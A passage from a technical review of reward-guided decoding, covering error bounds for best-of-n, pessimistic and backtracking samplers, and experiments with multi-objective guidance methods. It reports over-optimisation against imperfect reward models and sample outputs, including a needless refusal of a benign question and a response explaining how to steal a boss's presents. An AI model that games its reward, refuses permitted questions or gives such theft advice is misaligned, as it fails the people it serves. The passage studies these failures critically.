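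Their results depend on ε and on coverage, which measures how readily the base model writes the responses one is hoping for. For a target distribution π*, coverage is

C = E[ π*(y) / p(y) ], with y drawn from π*

where p(y) is the base model's probability for response y. If the target consists of the best 1% of the base model's responses, in their original proportions, each is 100 times as likely as before, and C is 100. Despite the name, a lower C means better coverage.

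Huang and colleagues prove a limit for every method that works only by sampling responses and scoring them. When C is at least 16, each such method falls short of the target's average quality by at least ¼√C × ε for some combination of true quality and reward model. With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, that shortfall is 0.125. The average error can be small even when the reward model is badly wrong about the best responses. For example, an error of 0.5 on the best 1% of responses and none elsewhere also gives ε = 0.05. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the reward model would still score the same responses wrongly.

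For best-of-n with a large enough n, they show that the shortfall is at most a constant times

C ln(1/ε)/n + √n × ε

The first term covers the risk that the sample contains no response as good as the target's, and it shrinks as n grows. The second term covers the harm from over-optimisation, and it grows with n. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the base model, because each of the n draws has only the base probability of producing it. The mean squared error on the chosen response is therefore at most nε², and the average error is at most √n × ε. With ε = 0.05, the limit on the average error is 0.2 at n = 16 and 0.8 at n = 256.

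The best n balances the two terms and makes the bound on the shortfall proportional to ε^⅔, up to a logarithmic factor. Making the reward model ten times as accurate lowers this bound by a factor of about 4.6, compared with 10 for the general limit. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which no choice of n does better. Choosing n is also hard in practice because the best n depends on C and ε, which vary from prompt to prompt and which the developer usually doesn't know.

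Best-of-n comes close to the general limit if the target never makes any single response much more likely than the base model does. For example, the "best 1%" target makes no response more than 100 times as likely, and a few hundred samples are about right for it. Targets that make a few responses enormously more likely are difficult, and the exponential formula for guidance can produce them.

### A sampler that stops short of the extremes

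Best-of-n has only one setting, n, which controls both how many responses the software looks at and how strongly it trusts the highest score. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism:

1. Draw n responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ for which the average of max(0, β × (score − λ)) over these responses is 1.
3. Draw new responses one at a time. Accept each with probability (score − λ)/(1 − λ), or never if its score is below λ.
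4. Return the first accepted response. If none of n responses is accepted, return one more draw from the base model.

Suppose four responses score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and β is 5. The cut-off is 0.4, because the four terms are 2.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, which average 1. A new response that scores 0.9 has an 83% chance of acceptance, and one that scores 0.6 has a 33% chance. Increasing β to 20 raises the cut-off to 0.7.

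The procedure samples approximately from the distribution that maximises the average score minus a penalty on the χ² divergence, which depends on the square of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. Under this penalty, a response's weight grows linearly with its score, rather than exponentially as it does under the KL penalty.

The difference shows up in the earlier example of over-optimisation, where one response in a hundred is worth 2 out of 10 but scores 10. Best-of-n returns this response 92% of the time at n = 256, and more often as n grows. Suppose for simplicity that all the other responses score 7. The pessimistic sampler with β = 1 then returns the bad response about 4% of the time, however large n becomes. A larger β weakens this protection. The sampler returns the bad response 31% of the time at β = 10 and every time at β = 100.

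With the best β, which is proportional to √C/ε, the shortfall is at most a constant times √C × ε. This matches the general limit, and a larger n can't raise the shortfall above this bound. The guarantee requires a sample size proportional to √C/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas the best n for best-of-n grows only as ε^−⅔. Huang and colleagues also prove that every method needs at least about 1/ε samples to reach the limit.

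The developer still has to choose β without knowing C or ε. Huang and colleagues suggest tuning β and making n as large as the computing budget allows. On GSM8K, with several base models, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the pessimistic sampler's accuracy did not fall.

These theorems cover a single reward model that scores whole responses. They also apply to several scorers if a fixed formula combines their scores into one, and ε is then the error of the combined score. Averaging four unbiased scorers with independent errors halves ε, which halves the general limit and lowers the bound for best-of-n by about 37%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reductions are 21% and 15%.

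The argument for best-of-n gives no useful guarantee when extended to blockwise selection. Choosing among 16 candidates at each of 16 blocks can make a response up to 16¹⁶ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) times as likely as under the base model. The square root of that factor, multiplied by any realistic ε, is far above 1. Blockwise selection may still work well, but a guarantee for it would have to account for the values at each step.

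### Small errors over many steps

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* provides such an analysis for one scorer. Its target is the guided distribution over whole responses, which multiplies each response's base probability by a weight. The weight is exp(βr) for a graded reward r, and 1 or 0 for a yes-or-no requirement. The value of a prefix is the average weight over the base model's completions of it. For a graded reward, this is V*, the value that takes continued guidance into account, on an exponential scale; for a yes-or-no requirement, it is the probability that the base model's completion meets the requirement.

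Let H be the number of steps in a response, where a step is a token or a block. If the values are exact and the target never more than doubles the probability of any one step, step-by-step rejection sampling takes about two draws per step, or about 32 draws for H = 16. Rejection sampling on whole responses may take 2¹⁶, or 65,536, draws.

Learned values are not exact, and the paper gives two examples of how their errors affect the output. In the first, the base model writes a string of the letters a, b and c, all equally likely, and the string must avoid c. The scorer overrates every prefix that ends in a by 10% and is otherwise exact, so reweighting chooses a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A string of 100 letters then has an average of 52.4 a's instead of 50, a shift of about half a standard deviation, which is hard to notice. A string of 10,000 letters has an average of 5,238 instead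 of 5,000, a shift of almost five standard deviations, so the guided strings barely overlap with typical strings from the target distribution.

All of these strings still avoid c, so a user who cares only about the requirement loses only variety. In the second example, the reward does fall. Each step is a 0 or a 1, the reward is the share of 1s, and the ideal guided distribution chooses 1 about 73% of the time. The scorer has the right values but one step late, so it scores only the earlier steps and gives both candidates for the current step the same value. Guidance then has no effect and the share of 1s stays at 50%, even though every value is within a factor of two of the truth.

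This kind of delay is plausible in real text. A scorer may not detect a wrong step in a proof until the next line depends on it, and by then blockwise selection would have discarded the alternatives.

Errors do not compound in this way if the scorer's values are consistent, that is, if they are the exact values for some other reward. The software can get such values by dividing the prefix's probability under a tuned copy of the base model by its probability under the base model. Training a value model by regression does not ensure consistency. The paper suggests that this difference explains why values implicit in a model guided token selection better than separately trained ones in earlier experiments.

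### Beam search with exact values

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* constructs cases in which guided beam search with pooled candidates fails even when the values are exact, so keeping several prefixes does not always protect against mistakes. For example, a response might consist of 20 symbols, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The reward is 1 if the first symbol is 0 and the last ten are all 0. Any response that starts with 1 gets a reward of 1/512, and the rest get 0.

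A prefix that starts with 0 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten 0s, so its expected reward is 1/1,024 throughout the first ten symbols. A prefix that starts with 1 is certain to earn 1/512. By the tenth symbol, there are 512 different prefixes that start with 1, all ranked above every prefix that starts with 0. Beam search therefore discards the good opening, 0, unless it keeps more than 512 prefixes. Every two symbols added to the response double that number, so the required beam width grows exponentially with the response's length.

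Sampling after reweighting by the same values does far better. It starts the response with 0 a third of the time. In the second half, every symbol other than 0 has a value of zero, so this method always completes the response correctly. It therefore needs three attempts on average, compared with about 2,000 for best-of-n.

A second construction shows that V* doesn't solve the problem. Responses that start with 1 now earn a reward of 0.5, and β is about 12.5. V* is 0.50 for responses that start with 1 and 0.44 for those that start with 0, so a beam of up to 512 prefixes ends with a reward of 0.5, whereas sampling from the ideal distribution gives an average reward of 0.67.

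Selection fails in both cases because it combines a value that averages over endings with a rule that keeps only the top scores. If the value were the best reward reachable from each prefix, even a beam of one would find the best response, but ordinary training doesn't estimate that quantity. The examples show that a wider beam can still miss a good ending when that ending is rare and nothing in the early steps points to it. They don't show that sampling is better in general, since beam search beats sampling in other cases.

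### Sampling with backtracking

The remedy in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* is VGB, a sampler that sometimes deletes the last step. It needs only one more option than reweighting:

1. Start with the prompt and an empty response.
2. Give each possible next step a weight equal to its base probability times the value of the extended prefix.
3. Give deletion of the last step a weight equal to the value of the current prefix. There is nothing to delete at the start, and a complete response can only be shortened.
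4. With probability one half, do nothing. Otherwise, pick one of the options at random in proportion to its weight.
5. Repeat the second to fourth steps a fixed number of times. If the result is a complete response, return it, and if not, start again.

Suppose the prefix "Use petrol" has a value of 0.6 and two equally likely continuations, with values of 0.1 and 0.3. The weights for moving forward are 0.05 and 0.15, and the weight for going back is 0.6, so a move deletes the last step 75% of the time. Backtracking can therefore correct a mistake even if the scorer detects it one step late.

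Errors in the values of intermediate prefixes slow the sampler's convergence but do not bias the distribution of finished responses. In the long run, the sampler moves from a prefix to any extension of it as often as it moves back, at a rate proportional to the extension's base probability times its value. A complete response connects only to the prefix just before it, so the time the sampler spends there is proportional to the response's base probability times its own value. If the finished responses have exact rewards, their proportions therefore match the target exactly.

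The main theorem assumes that the true reward is available for finished responses and that every intermediate value is within a factor f of the truth. Under these assumptions, VGB comes within total variation distance δ of the target distribution after about H² × f⁴ × ln(1/δ) moves, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Total variation distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. A run ends on a complete response with probability at least 1/(8fH).

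For H = 16 blocks and f = 1.5, H² × f⁴ is about 1,300, and the sampler may need up to 192 runs on average to end on a complete response. That gives about 250,000 moves, compared with 16 for reweighting. A modified sampler that stays longer on complete responses reduces the total by a factor of about H. These are worst-case figures, but they grow quickly with length, and token-level control of a 512-token reply means H = 512.

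The experiments stopped at the first complete response, a shortcut the theorem doesn't cover. On a bracket-matching task with a small language model trained from scratch, no tested setting of blockwise selection beat VGB on both accuracy and variety, even though the settings allowed at least as many base-model queries. On a synthetic task designed to produce delayed values, VGB found valid responses faster than reweighting. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote test cases for Python code, VGB matched the target's spread of lengths better than reweighting and did about equally well on two other measures. All of these tasks had yes-or-no requirements and short outputs, so the results provide little evidence about steering a long chat reply.

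### The accuracy that the guarantees require

An error bound at every prefix is hard for a trained model to meet. A second theorem for VGB requires only that, at each length, the ratio of estimated to true value and its inverse each average at most f over prefixes from the target distribution. It also doesn't require exact final rewards. But the number of moves then grows as H⁵ × f⁶/δ⁴, and the guarantee is weaker. VGB gives each response at least δ/(48Hf²) of its target probability, except for responses that together make up a share δ of the target distribution. With H = 16 blocks, f = 2 and δ = 0.1, a response's probability can be up to 30,720 times lower than its target, even outside that exception. If the requirement is yes-or-no and the software can check finished responses, it can then apply best-of-n to many VGB samples.

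The squared-error training described earlier controls a different kind of error, averaged over the base model's responses, so the scorer can still be useless where guidance needs it. Suppose a response of 40 binary symbols must match one particular string. A scorer that outputs zero for every prefix in the first half is never wrong by more than one in a million there, because the true values are no larger than that. But it gives no guidance for the first 20 symbols, so a search would need about a million attempts to find the right first half.

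Squared error in V* itself is no better. The paper proves that this error can be small over both the base model's responses and the target's and still leave any algorithm too little information to find a substantial part of the target without checking the true reward. For whole responses, by contrast, Huang and colleagues need only a bound on squared error. Retraining a value model on guided responses, as in MAVIS, brings its training data closer to the target, but doesn't by itself meet the conditions of the VGB theorems.

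### Several scorers over several steps

None of these three papers has a theorem about how errors compound when M separate scorers guide each step. In the string of a's and b's, if five scorers share a 10% overestimate, the output drifts as far as it would with one scorer. If each scorer's error is independent at each prefix, averaging cuts the error to about 4.5%, and the drift takes about five times as many steps to become as large. Real ensembles fall between these two cases, and a useful theorem would give the drift's growth in terms of the correlation between the scorers' errors.

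When the objectives differ, the theorems apply if a single value model predicts the combined reward. Adding separate V* predictions introduces the overestimate described earlier, which counts as a scorer error even when every prediction is exact. In the earlier example at β = 10, the gap of 0.43 is a factor of f = 74 on the exponential scale. VGB would still reach the right distribution if it had the exact combined reward at the end, but f⁴ would be about 30 million.

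The highest-minimum rule also breaks consistency, the property that the exact expected value of a prefix is the average of the values one step later. A weighted sum of expected values keeps this property, but the lower of two expected values doesn't. For the uncertain prefix in the earlier example, the lower value falls from 0.5 to 0 whichever ending the software chooses. By then, blockwise selection can't remove the prefix, but a sampler with backtracking could.

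## Experiments scored by reward models and judges

Most requests to a chat model have no single right answer, so experimenters need another way to tell whether guidance improves the responses. They usually guide a base model on 100 to about 1,000 test prompts and have reward models or a large language model grade the results.

Mudgal and colleagues first circulated *Controlled Decoding* in 2023. They compared the gain in reward with the increase in KL divergence, and later experiments followed this approach. They also reported that a value model could improve a base model other than the one it was trained for. Later studies use their method as a baseline. Son and colleagues run it with one objective at a time and with equal weights on all objectives. In their main test, the equal-weights version had a higher worst-case reward than every retrained model they tried.

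Three later methods have the most detailed results:

| Method | Base models | Scorers that guide | Test prompts | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMOD | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | one small value model with an output per objective | 1,000 or 1,024 per dataset | the guiding reward models; GPT-4o on one dataset |
| MAVIS | Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion), Alpaca (7 billion) | one value model of about 1 billion parameters per objective | 100 per dataset | the guiding reward models; Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) |
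| CAGE | Alpaca (7 and 65 billion), Llama 2 Chat (7 billion) | one token-level reward model per objective | 1,000 and 200 | reward models |

Apart from the larger Alpaca, these base models have between 2 and 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind current commercial assistants. RMOD and MAVIS use the same two public reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, both built on GPT-2 large, a 2019 model. A flaw in either reward model would affect both sets of results.

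### Raising the lowest score

RMOD gives more weight to whichever objective is doing worst, so Son and colleagues evaluate it by the lower of its scores. Their main test used 1,024 prompts from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, which mixes ordinary requests, such as designing a workout routine, with requests for insults or private information. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and RMOD chose among 16 candidates (K = 16) for each block of 16 tokens (B = 16).

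GPT-4o then scored each response out of 10 for helpfulness and, in a separate request, for harmlessness. A method won on a prompt if its lower score was higher than the base model's lower score. For example, scores of 6 and 9 beat scores of 5 and 10.

Two of the baselines, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), retrain the base model on both rewards with equal weight. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely, while DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. A third retrained model, the distilled version of RMOD, is the base model fine-tuned on RMOD's responses to 16,000 training prompts. It runs without guidance.

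| Method | Worst-case reward | GPT-4o win rate against the base model | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 1.27 | 59.1% | at most 27.7 |
| Equal weights | 1.12 | 57.6% | at most 28.1 |
| Distilled RMOD | 1.00 | 57.9% | 8.5 |
| Multi-objective GRPO | 0.78 | 54.6% | 336 |
| Multi-objective DPO | 0.39 | 52.8% | 0.6 |

RMOD's lead in reward over equal weights looks real, since it appears at all eight combinations of K and B for which Son and colleagues give figures. The lead ranges from 0.07 to 0.17.

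The GPT-4o result is much less clear. With 1,024 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, as large as the gap between 59.1% and 57.6%, which is about 15 prompts. Both methods answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would be more sensitive. But a lead of 15 prompts would still be statistically significant only if their outcomes differed on about 60 prompts or fewer, which is unlikely for randomly sampled text. If the outcomes were independent, it would take about 17,000 prompts to reliably detect a true gap of 1.5 points.

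RMOD leads GRPO by 4.5 points and DPO by 6.3, about two and three times the standard error of the difference, so the leads are probably real. They don't show that guidance is better than retraining, because neither retrained model is a well-matched comparison. The GRPO model is 336 nats from the base model, which suggests that its training did little to limit divergence, while the DPO model has hardly moved. A retrained model at an intermediate distance might have done better than either. For example, the distilled model, at 8.5 nats, does as well as equal-weights guidance when GPT-4o is the judge, although it needed training data generated by RMOD.

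GPT-4o and the reward models may also score different objectives lowest. Under the reward models, the lowest was harmlessness, and RMOD concentrated its weights on it when β was high. In a separate test, Son and colleagues used one reward model at a time to choose the best of 16 whole responses. Choosing for helpfulness gave a GPT-4o win rate of 58.5%, while choosing for harmlessness gave 51.1%. This is probably because GPT-4o already gave most responses high scores for harmlessness, so helpfulness was usually the lower score. RMOD may therefore have favored an objective on which most responses already scored well with GPT-4o.

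Block length had a larger effect on reward than the choice between RMOD and equal weights. With 16 candidates, RMOD's worst-case reward was 1.27 with blocks of 16 tokens and 0.80 with blocks of 256 tokens, the maximum length of a response. The bound on KL divergence also fell, from 27.7 to 3.0 nats, so the higher reward with shorter blocks may come partly from moving much further from the base model. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests, Son and colleagues tried block lengths from 4 to 128 tokens and saw the greatest improvement at 16 and 32. They suggest that a value model has trouble telling very short blocks apart.

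The UltraFeedback test had five objectives: safety, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Equal weighting traded some safety for gains on the other four, while RMOD raised the lowest of the five scores. When Son and colleagues removed safety, RMOD had a higher average reward than equal weighting on every remaining objective. This is odd because equal weighting is meant to maximize the average across objectives, so it should not score lower on all of them. It can happen if the value models are inaccurate or if the best block at one step leads to a worse response later. Some of the difference between the two rules may therefore come from prediction errors that happen to hurt one more.

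In a third test, Gemma wrote one-sentence comments on everyday situations, and a reward model estimated how far each comment supported values such as autonomy, justice and compassion. As the number of values rose to ten, the worst-case reward fell for both methods, but RMOD stayed ahead. Part of that fall is automatic, because the lowest of ten scores can't be higher than the lowest of any two of them. Some values seem to be harder than others. When Son and colleagues added the values in reverse order, the worst-case reward for the first two was lower than in the original order, but it still fell as they added more. The experiment shows that guiding a model towards many values is difficult, but it doesn't separate the effect of conflict between values from that of taking the minimum over a longer list.

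### Covering the range of weights

Because MAVIS and CAGE let the user choose the weights, experimenters run each method at several weightings, plot the average rewards, and see which method's Pareto front lies further out.

Carleton and colleagues tested MAVIS on the Helpful-Harmless prompts, on summaries of online posts, and on a safety dataset. They first fine-tuned the two Llama 2 models on 10,000 prompts per dataset to teach them the expected format, then froze them. Each method generated three responses to each of 100 prompts. The baselines included MOD, which multiplies the probabilities from copies of the model tuned for each objective, and rewarded soups, which averages the copies' parameters. On the Helpful-Harmless and summary data, MAVIS's Pareto front lay outside those of both methods at both model sizes. With the 7-billion-parameter model, MAVIS also matched or beat a set of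 models retrained separately for each weighting of the objectives, which would take too much computation for everyday use.

They also compared MAVIS on single objectives with models retrained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. These comparisons are fairer than the ones between RMOD and its retrained rivals, because the divergences are mostly similar:

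| Objective and base model | MAVIS reward | MAVIS KL (nats) | PPO reward | PPO KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 7 billion | 2.31 | 18.6 | 2.10 | 17.8 |
| Harmlessness, 7 billion | 2.66 | 4.7 | 2.46 | 4.2 |
| Humour, 7 billion | 2.38 | 3.8 | 2.36 | 10.4 |
| Helpfulness, 13 billion | 2.54 | 24.1 | 2.45 | 24.2 |
| Harmlessness, 13 billion | 2.77 | 11.3 | 2.76 | 11.4 |
| Humour, 13 billion | 2.47 | 9.2 | 2.48 | 12.1 |

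On the summary data, MAVIS led in three of four comparisons, bringing its total to eight of ten. Several of the leads are small, and Carleton and colleagues chose the number of training rounds using results on these same prompts. The table shows that small value models can match PPO with enough training rounds, but MAVIS would probably compare less favorably on new prompts.

On the safety dataset, with Alpaca as the base model, MAVIS's front extended beyond most of the front of PARM, which uses one reward model for all weightings. With all the weight on one objective, MAVIS scored 36% higher than PARM for helpfulness and 22% higher for harmlessness, though such percentages again mean little. One of PARM's sample responses at equal weights opens with a string of nonsense letters. But Carleton and colleagues had doubled PARM's guidance strength and made it sample at random to match MAVIS's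 settings, so PARM might do better with its usual settings.

The judge was Qwen 2.5, a language model with 72 billion parameters that had played no part in the guidance. It compared 100 pairs of responses generated with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and could declare a tie. The win rate is the share of all 200 verdicts in which MAVIS won.

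| Base model | Rival | MAVIS win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | MOD | 56.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Rewarded soups | 67.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Prompt-conditioned online DPO | 35.5% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | MOD | 59.5% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | Rewarded soups | 62% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | Prompt-conditioned online DPO | 62% |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | PARM | 52% |

Two verdicts on the same pair are not independent, so the standard error is between 3.5 and 5 points. MAVIS's wins over rewarded soups are convincing. Both results against MOD favour MAVIS, but each could be due to chance, and the 52% against PARM is indistinguishable from a draw.

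The most informative figure in the table is the 35.5% from the comparison with prompt-conditioned online DPO, which retrains one model to follow weights written into the prompt. Carleton and colleagues found that this model responded poorly to changes in the weights. With the 7-billion-parameter base model, its front matched MAVIS's at only one point. At equal weights, however, the judge clearly preferred its responses, so a user who always wants an even balance would have been better off with the retrained model. The result reversed with the larger base model, by far more than chance would explain. Results like these depend on how well the rival model was trained as well as on the two methods, and training may explain part of the reversal, since the smaller model was trained for 7,500 steps and the larger one for 5,000.

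Chen and colleagues use two measures for CAGE. The first, hypervolume, summarises each front as a single number. With two objectives, it is the area, measured from a chosen starting corner, containing every pair of scores that at least one point on the front equals or beats. In the first wasp example, responses A, B and C scored (9, 3), (7, 8) and (4, 9). Measured from (0, 0), they cover an area of 66, while B alone covers 56. A larger area means a better or wider set of choices, but the size of an improvement depends on the starting corner. The three responses cover 18% more than B alone from (0, 0) and 13% more from (−10, −10). The second measure, mean inner product, multiplies each weight by the matching reward, adds the results, and averages the totals over all the weightings.

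In the safety test, each method wrote responses to 1,000 prompts at eight weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Base model | Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 7 billion | MOD | 114 | 0.513 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | GenARM | 111 | 0.506 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | PARM | 103 | 0.502 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | CAGE | 261 | 0.795 |
| Alpaca, 65 billion | GenARM | 262 | 0.722 |
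| Alpaca, 65 billion | PARM | 222 | 0.657 |
| Alpaca, 65 billion | CAGE | 356 | 0.828 |

With the smaller Alpaca, CAGE's figures are 129% and 55% higher than the best rival's. Chen and colleagues report gains of over 200% and over 150%, apparently because they count a doubling as 200%. With the larger Alpaca, CAGE's lead in hypervolume falls to 36%. GenARM adds up the scores of separate token-level reward models. Moving it to the larger base model raised hypervolume about as much as replacing it with CAGE on the smaller one. A better base model may therefore reduce the benefit of combining scores in a more elaborate way, though two sizes of one model family are limited evidence.

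The CAGE+ variant uses the same kind of single reward model as PARM, so comparing the two mainly tests the game that combines the scores. CAGE+ reached a hypervolume of 177, compared with 103 for PARM and 261 for full CAGE, which uses separate reward models. Both the game and the separate models therefore seem to contribute to CAGE's higher hypervolume.

CAGE's advantage nearly disappeared on a second task, which used Llama 2 Chat, three objectives, 200 prompts and 31 weightings. Its hypervolume was 7.26 against 7.17 for GenARM, and its mean inner product was 0.723 against 0.684. Chen and colleagues found the gains mainly where helpfulness was one of the two conflicting objectives. The strength of the competing methods is also uncertain. PARM scored below GenARM with both sizes of Alpaca, although Carleton and colleagues had chosen PARM as their baseline because it had consistently beaten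 GenARM in earlier tests.

The results for the two Alpaca models also fit the argument by Xie and colleagues that some base models respond to guidance better than others. They report that *Merge and Guide* achieves a better Pareto front than existing methods and that its output follows the user's weights more closely. Because both the base model and the guidance change with those weights, this result is weaker evidence for guiding a frozen model. They measure success by the weighted sum of the same reward functions that define the objectives.

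Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-Objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-Verifiable Rewards*, also start with a retrained model. As Carleton and colleagues describe it, the method learns a process reward model during fine-tuning and uses it to search for responses that do well on several objectives at once. Because the method combines retraining with search, its overall results cannot show what guidance would achieve alone. The relevant comparison is the tuned model with and without search.

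### Grading with the guiding reward

In most of these experiments, the reward models that graded the text had also guided its generation, or had been used to train the value models that guided it. The grades therefore show only whether the method can find text that these reward models score highly. This is worth checking, because a search that cannot raise its own score is useless, but a high grade does not show that a reader would prefer the text.

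Sample responses show how reward scores can differ from what people want. One Helpful-Harmless prompt asks for a bad word. Both RMOD and equal-weights guidance decline and offer to discuss language instead. The helpfulness reward model scores RMOD's refusal 1.52 and the other 1.01, though neither provides the word. When Carleton and colleagues put all the weight on harmlessness, both MAVIS and the PPO model answered a question about their opinion of strippers with "I'm sorry, I'm not able to answer that question." With all the weight on helpfulness, MAVIS explained how to steal a boss's Christmas presents. The responses at these two extremes may score well on the objective being weighted, but few people would want an assistant that behaves like either.

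Earlier work on ensembles gives a rough idea of how much a guiding reward can overstate gains. In the summarisation experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, about a quarter of the apparent gain from choosing the best of 64 responses disappeared when reward models from other pretraining runs scored the responses. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats. The bound for RMOD's main setting is nearly nine times as large, and MAVIS reached 40 nats on the safety dataset with all the weight on harmlessness. These larger divergences leave more room for over-optimisation but don't prove it occurred.

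When both reward models and a judge score the same methods, the judge's grades usually match the reward models' on large differences and show little or no difference where the reward gap is small. GPT-4o ranks the five methods in the RMOD table in almost the same order as the reward models do, but equal-weights guidance leads the distilled model by 0.11 in reward and trails it by 0.3 points in win rate. MAVIS's Pareto front lies mostly outside PARM's, with better reward trade-offs, yet the two are nearly even in the judge's grades. However, MAVIS's largest reward gains were at the two ends of the front, and the judge graded only responses from the middle, so the two kinds of grade may be measuring different gaps.

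The evidence that guidance helps is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of combining scores. RMOD and equal weights both beat the unguided base model when GPT-4o is the judge, and the difference between them is too small to detect. CAGE reports the largest gains from a combination rule, but no independent judge checked its main results. In its safety test, the same two reward models assigned the initial rewards and graded the finished responses. Having an independent judge compare CAGE with GenARM at the same KL divergence would be more informative than a further increase in hypervolume.

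Sampling error also limits what the judge can show about over-optimisation. When Son and colleagues chose whole responses with the harmlessness reward model alone, the GPT-4o win rate fell from 52.7% with four candidates to 51.1% with 16. They plausibly attribute this to over-optimisation, but the fall is about as large as RMOD's lead over equal weights, so if either difference could be due to chance, both could.

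A language model is not a fully independent judge either. It may share a reward model's biases, such as the preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Son and colleagues print two pairs of responses, and both of RMOD's responses contain bullet points, while only one of the equal-weights responses does. They instruct GPT-4o to ignore length but do not mention layout. Two responses are far too few to show that RMOD favors lists, but if it does, a judge with the same preference would miss the problem.

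Human raters gave none of the grades for RMOD or MAVIS and none of those in CAGE's main results. People influenced the outcomes only indirectly, for example through the preference data used to train some of the reward models. Carleton and colleagues justify their judge by citing evidence that Qwen 2.5 agrees with people about as well as GPT-4o does. But a judge that agrees with people on typical pairs of responses may not reliably detect a difference of two or three points between similar methods. A human comparison of RMOD and equal-weights responses would need only 1,000 prompts, with one verdict per prompt, to reliably detect a preference of about 54% to 46% or stronger.

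## Experiments with checkable answers and reports from working systems

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can check the final answer in each response against it. The models that guide the text play no part in this check, so guidance that only raises their scores does not improve measured accuracy. Mathematics is therefore a stricter test of step-by-step selection than the experiments in the previous section, where the reward models that guided the text often graded it as well.

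Most of these studies use one scorer and one objective, correctness. They test the selection procedure and the scorer's quality, but offer little evidence on how to combine several scores.

In 2024, Snell, Lee and colleagues compared guided beam search with best-of-n on mathematics problems. Beam search did better at small budgets and on harder problems, but lost this advantage at large budgets. They also adapted the search settings to each problem's difficulty. Wang and colleagues consider this less practical than fixed settings because it requires estimating the difficulty first.

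### Value-guided search on competition mathematics

Wang and colleagues tested their search on 120 problems from four high-school competitions held in 2024 and 2025. The base models were reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the value model had 1.5 billion. The budget is the number of blocks the base model generates at each step, so a budget of 256 uses roughly as many tokens as 256 whole responses.

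The table gives the accuracy of the smallest base model at a budget of 256. In both columns, a weighted majority vote picks the final answer. (The paper's abstract gives the budget for its best result as 64, but the results table and a figure caption give 256.)

| Scorer | Whole responses | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1.5 billion | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Standard reward model, 1.5 billion | 40.6% | 42.3% |
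| Math-Shepherd process reward model, 7 billion | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math process reward model, 7 billion | 39.8% | 40.2% |

A single response from this base model was right 19.4% of the time, and a majority vote among 256 responses, with no scorer, reached 39.7%. Weighting the votes with the value model added 3.5 points, and guiding the search with it added another 2.5, so most of the improvement came from sampling many responses and counting answers.

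A lead of 2.5 points is only three problems out of 120, but there was a lead in all four competitions, ranging from 1.6 to 3.9 points. Wang and colleagues tuned the block length and the number of continuations per prefix on one of the four, but this tuning does not explain the lead, which averages 2.6 points on the other three.

They also ran the same search with blocks chosen at random, using the value model only for the final vote. Choosing blocks by value gave higher accuracy across the budgets they tried, so the gain came at least partly from the value model's choices during the search.

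Search had this advantage over best-of-n only when the software chose the final answer by vote, not when it returned the single highest-scoring response. This is probably because the same value model had already selected the surviving responses, so the highest-scoring one was especially likely to be overrated. A vote reduces this problem because overrated responses would have to agree on the same wrong answer to win.

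Some of the gain may come from more responses finishing within the 16,384-token limit. Up to half of the smallest model's unguided responses reached that limit, often without giving an answer. The value model learned to score unfinished responses as failures, and guided responses were about 12% shorter on average. In tasks where the base model rarely reaches the limit, search would lose this part of its advantage.

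The 7-billion-parameter model reached 56.4% with guided search at a budget of 128, compared with 50.5% for a plain majority vote. The 14-billion-parameter model, at a budget of 64, reached 61.0% with search and 59.6% with the vote, and on one competition search scored 59.6% while the vote scored 67.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the value model, trained on endings written by the smallest base model, was less suited to the largest one's reasoning. The smaller budget may also have contributed. These comparisons do not include a vote weighted by the value model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from search.

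### Scorers that work on whole solutions but not on prefixes

Search guided by the two 7-billion-parameter process reward models in the table brought almost no improvement, although both were much larger than the value model. Two other studies help explain how a model that is decent at scoring can still guide search poorly.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained a scorer on solutions labelled with the place where they first went wrong. At each step, the scorer estimates the chance that the solution goes irretrievably wrong there, given that it was still on track before. The score of a partial solution is the chance that it is still on track after all its steps so far. If three steps have chances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 of going wrong, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68.

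The experiment tested a 3-billion-parameter base model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It used a guided beam search with pooled candidates and varied the number of prefixes, W, while holding the total number of candidates fixed. When W equals the number of candidates, each prefix gets one continuation and nothing is discarded until the end, so the procedure is best-of-n. The table compares three scorers trained on the same data, each built on a 7-billion-parameter model. The implicit scorer learned only from whether final answers were right.

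| Candidates per step | Prefixes kept | Conditional scorer | Standard process reward model | Implicit scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 (best-of-n) | 56.0% | 53.6% | 54.1% |
| 8 | 4 | 60.6% | 55.7% | 50.3% |
| 8 | 2 | 58.3% | 54.1% | 46.3% |
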